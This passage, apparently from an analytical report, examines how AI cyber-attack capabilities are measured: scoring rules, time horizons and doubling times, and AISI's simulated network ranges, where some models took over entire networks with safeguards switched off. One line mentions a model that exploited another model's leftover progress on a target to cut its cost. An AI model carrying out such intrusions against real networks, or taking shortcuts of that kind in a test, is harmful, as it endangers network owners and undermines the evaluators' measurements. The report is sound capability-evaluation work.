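Retesting is possible only while the old model remains available, but it need not be very expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Testers should develop the scaffold on separate tasks, as AISI did, because otherwise they may build in tricks that work only on the test.

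### Refusals and model versions

If a model refuses 20% of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest, its score is 48%, unless the testers count refusals separately. Leaving out the refused tasks does not fully solve the problem, because those tasks may be harder than the others or test different skills.

Refusals can reverse the trend in scores. OpenAI's figures suggest that GPT-6 Astra refuses harmful cyber requests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so an outside group limited to the public versions could find that Astra, the more capable model, scored lower. These scores would fairly measure what an ordinary user gets from each product, but testers could not put them on the same trend line as scores from versions without safeguards.

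A model's name alone does not identify which version the testers used. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the later one scored higher. Testers should therefore report the date and the developer's label for the checkpoint with the score.

### Counting attempts

Agents do not behave exactly the same way each time, so testers usually run each task more than once. They can report the average success rate of a single attempt, often called pass@1, or count a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, called pass@k. For example, if each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, pass@1 is 20% but pass@5 is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%.

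The best score in the original CVE-Bench evaluation was 13%, with five attempts allowed. Peters, whose 2025 work led to the Lyptus study, cites a score of 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same benchmark with only one attempt (pass@1). Because the later model had fewer attempts, the real improvement was larger than the two scores suggest, unless other conditions made the later test easier.

Whether pass@k or pass@1 is more informative depends on the attack. Pass@k is a reasonable measure for someone searching for a flaw in their own copy of a program, because they can fail a hundred times without consequences. Someone inside a monitored network may get only one attempt before the defenders notice, so pass@1 is closer to what matters. McFadyen and colleagues compromised by counting a task as solved only if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts, which excluded single lucky runs.

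Testers also have to decide whether to use a fixed token budget on one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line as they do in cyber tasks, but not on cyber tasks themselves. Dividing 10 million tokens among ten attempts raised the average share of tasks solved from 66% to 72%, but one long attempt worked better for Claude Opus 4.6.

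Any of these figures is unreliable if it is based on too few attempts. Peters ran each task only once in his first study and planned three to five runs for the next. The number of runs can also vary within a single chart. For The Last Ones, AISI averaged 15 runs of Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so a bend in the curve at 10 million could come from the smaller sample.

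### Money and time

Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that are stuck and will not succeed. Suppose one of ten attempts succeeds when the average attempt costs $2, five succeed when it costs $5, and six succeed when it costs $20. The cost per success is $20, then $10, then about $33.

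AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget that captures most of a model's ability without overspending. That seems sensible for estimating what an attacker with many possible targets would pay. It is less useful for finding a model's limit, because a well-funded attacker who wants one particular target may pay for the sixth success.

### What to report with a score

Others can interpret or repeat a test only if they know its conditions. The list below covers the conditions that can most easily change a cyber score.

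| Condition | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, test date and reasoning setting |
| Safeguards | Which were on; how many tasks the model refused; how the testers scored refusals |
| Token budget | The cap per attempt; whether it includes input, output and reasoning; whether the agent knew it |
| Scaffold | Version, memory method, and how much tuning it had and on which tasks |
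| Tools and hints | Software, internet access, source code, descriptions of the flaw, and feedback on wrong answers |
| Attempts | Runs per task, answers allowed per run, and whether one success was enough |
| Time | Limits on turns and hours, and what happened to runs that reached them |
| Money | Average and highest cost per run, including fees for outside tools |
| Discarded runs | How many and why, for instance technical faults or cheating |

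AISI noted in its work with Irregular that some organisations report their limits but that the practice is inconsistent. The units also vary. When McFadyen and colleagues compared their budgets with those of published tests, they found limits set in output tokens, turns or hours, so they had to estimate how many total tokens each one allowed. An output-token limit is much looser than the same limit on all tokens, because an agent rereads much of its record at every step.

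For tracking trends, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve. Readers can then compare models at any budget in that range and see whether performance was still improving at the largest one. This would show much of what AISI's cap hides, but testers would still need harder tasks to estimate the missing time horizons.

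## Estimating a time horizon and its doubling time

A time horizon measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take people, so models that manage two-minute puzzles and models that manage eight-hour puzzles fit on the same scale. METR developed the method for software engineering. Sean Peters (2025), a software engineer, applied it to attack tasks as a hobby project, and AISI and Lyptus Research have made larger-scale estimates. Peters values the measure because non-specialists can follow it. A policymaker would learn much more from hearing that models complete half of the attack tasks that take a person six minutes than from a score of 40% on CyberGym.

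A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take an expert. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, but the model itself may take ten minutes or a whole day. Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Because this is the model's running time, we can't infer a time horizon from it.

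### From task times to a curve

Testers first assign each task a human completion time. They can time experts at work, look up how long competitors took, or ask experts for an estimate. They then run the model on every task and record each success and failure.

Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models too, so the success rate falls as human time rises. Testers describe the fall with a logistic curve:

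$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as $t$ increases. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Fitting the curve means finding the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

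The formula comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. They estimate each question's difficulty from the students' answers. METR instead used the time humans take to complete each task as its difficulty.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of length changes the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. For the hypothetical model in the table, with $h=4$ hours and $\beta=0.7$, each doubling roughly halves the odds.

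| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

To find the 80% horizon exactly, set the probability to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 0.25, so $\beta\log_2(h/t)=\ln 4\approx 1.386$, and

$$t_{80}=h\cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}=240\times 2^{-1.98}\approx 61\text{ minutes}.$$

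The gap between the two horizons depends on $\beta$. If the 50% horizon is four hours, the 80% horizon is about two hours when $\beta$ is 1.4 and only 15 minutes when it is 0.35. Readers therefore need to know which horizon a tester is reporting. AISI's figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an 80% horizon. If $\beta$ were 0.7 for that model, its 50% horizon would be a little over an hour.

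The curve uses human time as its only measure of a task's difficulty, which is a simplification. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. Faulty tasks also cause errors. Peters found that some tasks in existing benchmarks were impossible to solve. Every model fails such a task, and the fitting procedure counts the failure as a lack of ability. In a suite with only a few long tasks, a single broken one could lower the estimated horizon of every strong model.

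### From several models to a doubling time

Once testers have a time horizon for each model, they plot the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line to only the frontier models, the most capable ones at the time. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon grows exponentially, and the doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double along that line.

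Suppose three frontier models come out six months apart and have horizons of 10, 20 and 80 minutes. The horizon has doubled three times in twelve months, and the fitted line gives a doubling time of four months. Without the last model the estimate would be six months, and without the first it would be three. Real series have more points, but often only a few more.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time only if the percentage error varies with task length. If the recorded times are all double the correct values, every horizon is also doubled and the doubling time stays the same. But if the recorded times are right for short tasks and increasingly exaggerated for long ones, an apparent doubling might be only 0.8 of a doubling. A measured doubling time of 4.7 months would then correspond to a true doubling time of 5.9 months. These errors are a particular worry because experts have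 timed relatively few long tasks.

### AISI's series

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. If $\beta$ is about the same for every model, the ratio between the two horizons stays fixed and they must double at the same rate, so their agreement is not extra evidence for the eight-month estimate.

By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen from eight months to 4.7. The newer figure is for the 80% horizon and covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At this rate the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier rate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends. All these results come from AISI's narrow cyber suite, which caps each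 task at 2.5 million tokens.

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks in the suite. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which may be too high or too low. Six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for these.

The trend line is also fitted to a small number of models. AISI recalculated the doubling time for the models before Mythos Preview, leaving out one at a time, and got results between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model produces the trend. Even so, over two years, a doubling time of 4.1 months means 58-fold growth, while one of 5.0 months means 28-fold. The range is also not a full margin of error, because each recalculation used the same tasks and the same human times.

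AISI used a bootstrap to estimate how much each horizon depends on the choice of tasks. It drew 1,000 random samples from its tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the horizon for each sample. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon might have changed with a different selection of similar tasks. It cannot show the effect of tasks unlike any in the suite, and AISI acknowledges that the suite covers only some of the skills that real attacks need.

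For the two newest models, the upper ends of these ranges were very high because the models solved nearly all the longest tasks. At such high success rates, a small difference in the success rate changes the estimated horizon a lot. For example, if two models with $\beta=0.7$ succeed on 95% and 99% of tasks that take an expert ten hours, the formula gives 80% horizons of about 47 hours and 240 hours. On a trend that doubles every 4.7 months, that is a difference of 11 months.

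Testers can hardly distinguish these models with only six long tasks. If each task took ten hours, the weaker model would solve all six 74% of the time with one attempt at each, and the stronger model would do so 94% of the time. Repeating the six tasks would measure each model's performance on them more precisely, but testers would still know little about performance on other ten-hour tasks. They need more long tasks, including some that take well over 12 hours.

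### Lyptus Research's series

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of Peters's work, used 291 tasks, and ten professional security practitioners helped set the human times. The Decoder reports that the 50% horizon in this study doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. With the standard budget, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 3.2 hours and GPT-5.3 Codex had one of 3.1 hours, according to a summary of Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452*. Both models lay above both fitted lines, so the newest models were already ahead of the trend in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

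Lyptus also found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5.7 months. That lag equals the doubling time since 2024, so the best open-weight model would have about half the horizon of the best closed one.

The study's budget helps explain why human timings are scarce. On the Manifund grant page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters put the cost of the published cyber work at about $70,000, including about $10,000 for the experts. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that buys 100 hours, or about 20 minutes for each of the 291 tasks. This is too little time for experts to work through many tasks that take several hours, so testers have to rely on estimates for most of them.

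### Why the starting year matters

Lyptus's two doubling times differ because growth was slower before 2024. A single exponential curve from 2019 averages the slow and fast periods, so it overstates early growth and understates recent growth. Starting in 2024 avoids this but leaves fewer models to fit the curve to. Testers who choose the starting date after seeing the data can also make an acceleration look sharper than it was. AISI had a reason for its choice, though, because reasoning models were a new type of model.

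Comparing Lyptus's study with the one it grew from, by Peters, shows another weakness of estimates that go back to 2019. In July 2025, Peters estimated a doubling time of about five months, while Lyptus later found 9.8 months over almost the same years. The studies shared several sets of tasks, and both started with GPT-2, a model from November 2019.

Much of the disagreement seems to concern GPT-2. Lyptus's chart starts at about 30 seconds. Peters's best models had a horizon of six minutes in mid-2025, and halving that for every five months back to November 2019 gives about 0.03 seconds, while his shortest task took half a second. A horizon below the shortest task is extrapolated from the shape of the curve, and small changes in how testers run or grade an old model can change it a lot.

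The early models' horizons also rest on a different kind of task. Peters needed very short tasks because old models failed anything longer, so 362 of his 552 tasks required the model only to write or complete a command, and the longest of these took a person about four minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work as agents, so he scored them zero on every CTF task without running them. Their horizons mostly reflect how well they knew command-line syntax, while those of later models also reflect whether they could exploit a security flaw.

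Peters's frontier series also has a 27-month gap between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. He wanted to include GPT-4 and early Claude and Gemini models, but their developers no longer offered them to the public. For all these reasons, the estimates that start in 2024 are more reliable measures of recent progress, even though they cover less time.

### How to get a doubling time of 1.4 months

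Peters reported a horizon of six minutes in July 2025. Lyptus later measured 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model of February 2026. The second horizon is 32 times the first, which is five doublings. Someone who joined the two figures would conclude that horizons doubled every

$$7\text{ months}/5=1.4\text{ months}.$$

Part of the error comes from the dates, because Peters published his note in July 2025 but his best models had come out between April and June. Counting from their release gives one doubling every 1.6 to 1.9 months, still about three times as fast as the trend in either study.

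The larger error is that Lyptus had changed the method. These were the main differences:

| | Peters, July 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human times | Mostly his own estimates, made with AI help | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals |
| Longer tasks | Only CTF puzzles | CTF puzzles and flaws in real software |
| Limit per CTF task | 15 or 25 tool calls | Normally 2 million tokens |

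The human times probably account for a good part of the jump. Peters had competition records only for Cybench, which uses the time the first team took to solve each task, and he used those times to guide his estimates for the other CTFs. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the fastest team is quicker than a typical expert. Peters agreed and said this could be a significant reason his horizons were so low. If a typical expert needed five times as long as the fastest team, for example, all the horizons anchored on those records would be five times too short.

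The limit on tool calls may also have mattered, because an agent allowed 25 commands may be cut off before it finishes a task that takes a person several hours, however capable it is.

If horizons doubled every 5.7 months, as in Lyptus's own trend, they grew roughly threefold in the eight to ten months between Peters's best models and Opus 4.6. Lyptus's method would then have given the models of spring 2025 a horizon of about an hour, and the change of method would account for the remaining tenfold difference in the 32-fold increase. Progress may account for somewhat more of the increase than this, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend.

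Lyptus avoided the problem within its own study by running old and new models on the new tasks. Peters's six-minute figure is still usable for comparing the models he tested with one another.

### Comparison with software engineering

METR's software engineering results are a useful check because METR used different tasks and different human timings. Its original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months. AISI recalculated the doubling time from METR's later results, using the 80% horizons of frontier models from OpenAI's o1-preview (late 2024) onward, and got 4.2 months. That is close to the 4.7 months AISI estimated from its own cyber suite.

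| Estimate | Horizon | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3-fold | Peters |
| Cyber, November 2025 estimate | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold | AISI |
| Cyber, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | AISI |
| Cyber, since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold | The Decoder, on Lyptus |
| Cyber, since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | The Decoder, on Lyptus |
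| Software, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold | AISI, from METR's results |

The agreement makes it less likely that AISI's rate comes from mistakes in its own task times, but it is weaker evidence about the future because the two series mostly follow the same general-purpose models. If developers ran out of ways to improve those models, both trends would probably slow.

Although the horizons grew at similar rates, Peters's six minutes was about a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software at the time. Besides the fast competition times, he suggested that the gap arose because attack tasks give an agent less feedback than programming does, and because one wrong step can ruin an exploit, whereas a programmer can usually find and correct a mistake.

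Adding Mythos Preview to METR's series shortened the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This might mean the model's gain was larger on cyber tasks than on general software work. But METR's tasks may also have been too short to measure the full gain.

### Did 2026 break the trend?

In May 2026, AISI wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above its earlier trends, but that it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. On 4 June, Meserole told the US congressional subcommittee that the latest models were in line with long-term trends and did not represent a sudden jump. He was not responding to AISI, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

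Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench cannot settle the dispute. The best models had already solved about four fifths of the benchmark by late 2025, so a model on trend might have reached 100% by spring, and a model far above trend would have too. Meserole's main evidence for a steady trend, the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, has the same problem.

A perfect score can reveal a break from the trend if the trend predicted a low score. AISI's long tasks are an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If it was on the 4.7-month trend, a model on that trend in April 2026 would have an 80% horizon of about 45 minutes. With $\beta=0.7$, that model would solve an eight-hour task only 27% of the time and would have less than a one in 2,000 chance of solving six independent tasks of that length. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's long tasks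 on every attempt.

The conclusion does not depend much on the value of $\beta$, which is invented here, or on whether Sonnet 4.5 was below the trend. Even if the model on trend had an 80% horizon of three hours, four times as long, it would have only about a 5% chance of solving all six. The long tasks are therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was above AISI's trend, but not of how far above.

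Meserole also cited previously unknown flaws found by AI systems: one in the database program SQLite in the summer of 2024, 15 in several projects in late spring 2025, and roughly 20 found by Google's Big Sleep agent that summer. He did not fit a curve to these numbers, but going from one to 20 in a year means doubling about every 2.8 months. At that rate, the count would have reached about 150 by April 2026. Anthropic claimed thousands for Mythos Preview, far more than the trend would predict. But the counts also reflect how much people search and spend, so they are poor evidence of either a steady trend or a jump in capability.

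In June 2026, Epoch AI published a later estimate that uses an index instead of a time horizon. The index combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits. Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

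Epoch's index showed a gap between the two models because it included newer tests that neither had nearly completed. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym (a set of 898 real flaws), AISI's ranges and a test of attacks on Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). The index therefore partly overlaps with AISI's evidence, but not with the narrow suite's time horizons. Its results also depend on which version of the model the testers used, since an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored about the same as GPT-5.5.

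Irregular's CyScenarioBench, one of the tests in the index, still left room for higher scores when GPT-6 Astra came out. Epoch lists 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Irregular later reported an average of 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Progress evidently continued after April, but these scores do not show whether it sped up, partly because a score of 0% does not show how far a model is from its first success. Developers also reported some of the scores themselves, and their scaffolds may have differed, although Irregular told Epoch that results from different companies were comparable.

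By December, AISI had become more confident. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute saw no sign yet that the acceleration would slow. The Zero Energy result supports the claim that models improved greatly between spring and autumn. It is much weaker evidence about the rate, because a doubling time can't be estimated from one range that a model either solves or fails. A slowdown would also be hard to notice while the best models complete most of AISI's tests.

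On balance, the evidence suggests that the leading models of 2026 were above the earlier cyber trends. It is still unclear whether they began a new, faster exponential trend. To find out, testers would need to measure several more models on tasks long enough for all of them to fail some.

Meserole also argued that policymakers should not have been surprised, because capabilities had been rising for nearly two years. A break in the trend would not refute this argument. Anyone who followed the tests could have expected much stronger models in 2026, but even the people who measured the trend underestimated how much stronger they would be. AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year and progress still exceeded them, according to the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro (*2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*).

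## Testing attacks on whole simulated networks

Each task behind AISI's time horizons is one self-contained problem. Someone attacking a company has to solve many problems in a row, and what they can try next depends on what they have already gained. AISI and other testers use cyber ranges to measure how well AI agents can do this.

### Planning, chaining and recovery

An agent in a range usually starts in one part of a simulated network and has a goal in another. It has to find out which machines exist and decide which to work on first, without knowing which will help it reach the goal. Something it finds early may become useful only much later, so it has to keep track of what it has gained. It also has to recover from its own mistakes, for example by noticing that it has crashed a service it needed and finding another way forward.

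Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or fix errors they caused themselves. Irregular builds its scenarios around attack trees, which are diagrams of what an attacker must have achieved before each step becomes possible. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on these scenarios but solved 20 of Irregular's 22 separate challenges at least once. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because solving a challenge at least once is a more lenient standard than an average.

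Long chains also magnify small differences in reliability. If an attack has 32 steps and an agent has the same independent probability $p$ of completing each one, it completes the whole attack with probability $p^{32}$. This probability is 19% when $p$ is 95%, 52% when it is 98% and 72% when it is 99%. A new model could score only slightly higher than its predecessor on single tasks but complete a range several times as often. Real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry, so the formula only illustrates the effect.

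AISI began by adapting public CTF puzzles. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented the monitoring an attacker would face. AISI therefore started building its own networks, with realistic layouts and a mix of operating systems.

Testers need to restore a range to its original state after each run, because any progress left over from one run would make every later run easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against the same target.

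### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The attack has 32 steps across four subnets (separate sections of the network), and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The designers planted the network's weaknesses, and the agent starts with access to the network.

AISI scores each run by the number of steps completed and by whether the agent reached the end. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview an average of 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs.

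Step counts are useful when no model finishes, because they still show which one got further. But agents with very different results can have the same average. In a 32-step attack, an agent that always gets stuck after step 16 has the same average as one that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the rest, though only the second ever takes over the network. Steps also vary in difficulty, so 16 steps may be much less than half the work.

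Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps, only a little more than Opus 4.6's overall average. About four fifths of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three complete runs.

GPT-5.5 later also finished 3 of 10 runs. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10.

No tested model could solve the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Under the narrow cyber suite's cap of 2.5 million tokens, no model would have finished, so the range would have shown no difference in completed attacks between Mythos Preview and its predecessors.

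In July, an open-weight model also finished the range. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot released the model just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

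Those three months are a poor measure of how far Kimi K3 was behind. In another part of the assessment, the leading US models produced full exploits on 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 produced none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An agent can evidently get through a deliberately vulnerable network without being able to build the most demanding kind of exploit.

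Completion rates on different ranges are not comparable, so saying that a model "solved a cyber range" means little unless the reader knows which range it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% success rate on a set of range exercises in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), but it never finished The Last Ones, a different range.

### Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office-style systems that come before the industrial ones, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

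In any chained test, an agent that fails early never reaches the later steps, so testers don't learn how well it would have done on them. Testers could measure the later skills separately by starting some runs partway through, with the earlier steps already done.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. Models had then completed both ranges AISI was using in May 2026. Two ranges were too few for AISI to calculate time horizons.

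### What ten runs can show

A run on a cyber range can take hours and tens of millions of tokens, so testers do only a few. The table gives an exact 95% confidence interval for each result, which shows the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with it.

| Range and model | Complete runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
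| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones, Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and the older one in 3 of 10, but this difference could easily be luck. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time when nine successes fell at random among the twenty runs (Fisher's exact test, $p\approx0.37$). The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, testers would need more than 40 runs of each version.

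The Cooling Tower results point in the same direction, which makes a real improvement more plausible, but they are not conclusive either. Even if the older checkpoint had also failed all ten attempts there, its 0 of 10 would not differ significantly from the newer checkpoint's 3 of 10 ($p\approx0.21$).

The same calculation applies to Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which succeeded in 0 and 3 of their 10 runs, respectively. AISI had run six earlier models, including Opus 4.6, a total of 40 times with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and none of those runs succeeded. If all 50 runs had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that all three successes would fall among Mythos Preview's ten is about 0.6%. The pooled comparison includes some weaker models, so it is good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than its predecessors as a group, but not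 that it was better than the best of them. The difference in average steps is more informative about that.

### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones built a route to the end, so they knew an agent could reach it. They tried to build Zero Energy without such a route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network that has no intentional path to compromise and went through threat modelling and a security review of its design.

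The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its architecture. The review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites another outlet's summary. It was therefore uncertain before the first run whether anyone could solve the range.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three domains, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others. According to Help Net Security, the protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which watches each machine for suspicious activity.

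Each agent started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, with no login details for any of the domains. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, which it had to prove by recovering the stored hash of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it this objective but no hints or internet access.

| Model | Complete runs | Median time | Median cost |
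|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an infrastructure problem that Mathur describes as unrelated to the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and Engadget reports that its fastest run cost about $50. Both Astra models succeeded every time, so their completion rates don't show which is better, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's.

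The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would have all the failures and GPT-6.2 Astra all the successes would be one in 455, even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts.

AISI also saw the agents form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments to test them, combine what they learned on different systems, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges, where an agent could succeed by finding weaknesses that someone had planted. On Zero Energy, an agent had to work out whether a weakness existed. The new behaviour may therefore come partly from the new test and not only from the new models.

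### The conditions of the test

A misconfigured router in the range changed what Zero Energy measured. AISI had intended the agents to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the agents could reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. They still had no login details. The runs therefore began from what security specialists call assumed compromise, as if the attacker were already inside the network.

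The results therefore show that the models could go from a foothold to control of the research domain, but not that they can break into a hardened network from outside. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review had missed the error. Reviewers of real networks presumably miss similar ones, so a network labelled "hardened" may still have holes. But the accidental hole made this a weaker test than the one AISI had designed.

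Some of the other conditions made the task easier than a real attack, and some made it harder. The table shows the likely effect of each.

| Condition | Likely effect on the agents |
|---|---|
| Developer's cyber safeguards off | Easier than with the public product, which might refuse or interrupt the work |
| No security team and no human or AI response to incidents | Easier, because nobody investigated alerts or shut the intruder out |
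| Some Windows protections off, including Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets | Probably easier |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | Probably easier, because later fixes were missing |
| A single, narrow goal | Easier than also having to steal data, cause damage or stay hidden |
| Small network on the company's own premises | Unclear: less to search, but no neglected old machines |
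| No cloud services or real users | Unclear: fewer systems to get past, but also fewer human mistakes to exploit |
| No internet access | Harder, because the agent could not look anything up or download tools |
| No human help | Harder than for an attacker who can guide the agent |

AISI switched off the Windows protections because they did not work well on its simulated machines, which ran inside other simulated machines. This may have affected the results, because the goal involved a login secret and Credential Guard protects such secrets. Measuring the effect would require rerunning the range with Credential Guard on. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's Haigh thought Zero Energy might still be more secure than many live company networks.

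AISI nevertheless described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post. It said the models' novel behaviour made it think they could do more than the test had shown. This is a judgment by people who read the records of the runs, not a measurement. AISI also noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. A model that has solved every run also cannot score any higher, even if it is capable of more.

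The claim is convincing as a statement about the models' ability, because an agent that has done something under certain conditions can do at least that much under them, and might do more with better tools. It does not establish a minimum success rate against real companies. Most of the conditions that made Zero Energy easier were features of the target, and adding the missing defences could lower the success rate by any amount.

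### Twelve runs on one network

Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy reliably. If its true success rate were $p$, the probability of twelve successes in a row would be $p^{12}$. That falls to 5% when

$$p=0.05^{1/12}\approx0.78,$$

so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11, the figure is 76%. If its interrupted run had counted as a failure, it would be 66%.

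This calculation is about more runs of the same model on the same network with the same set-up. Repeating the test shows how much the result depends on luck within a run, such as which idea the agent tries first, but not how much it depends on the network, which was the same each time. Fixing one weakness, such as the router error, could reduce the success rate from 100% to zero if all twelve runs relied on it, but might make little difference if the agents found several independent routes.

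To make a claim about company networks in general, testers would have to treat each network as one observation. Zero Energy was not a random draw from all networks of its kind. AISI designed it for a purpose, and its lack of cloud services alone makes it unusual today. Even if it had been a random draw, the same formula would give a lower bound of $0.05^{1/1}$, or 5%, for the share of such networks that the model could solve, based on one success on one network. To raise that bound to 78%, the model would have to solve twelve different networks out of twelve.

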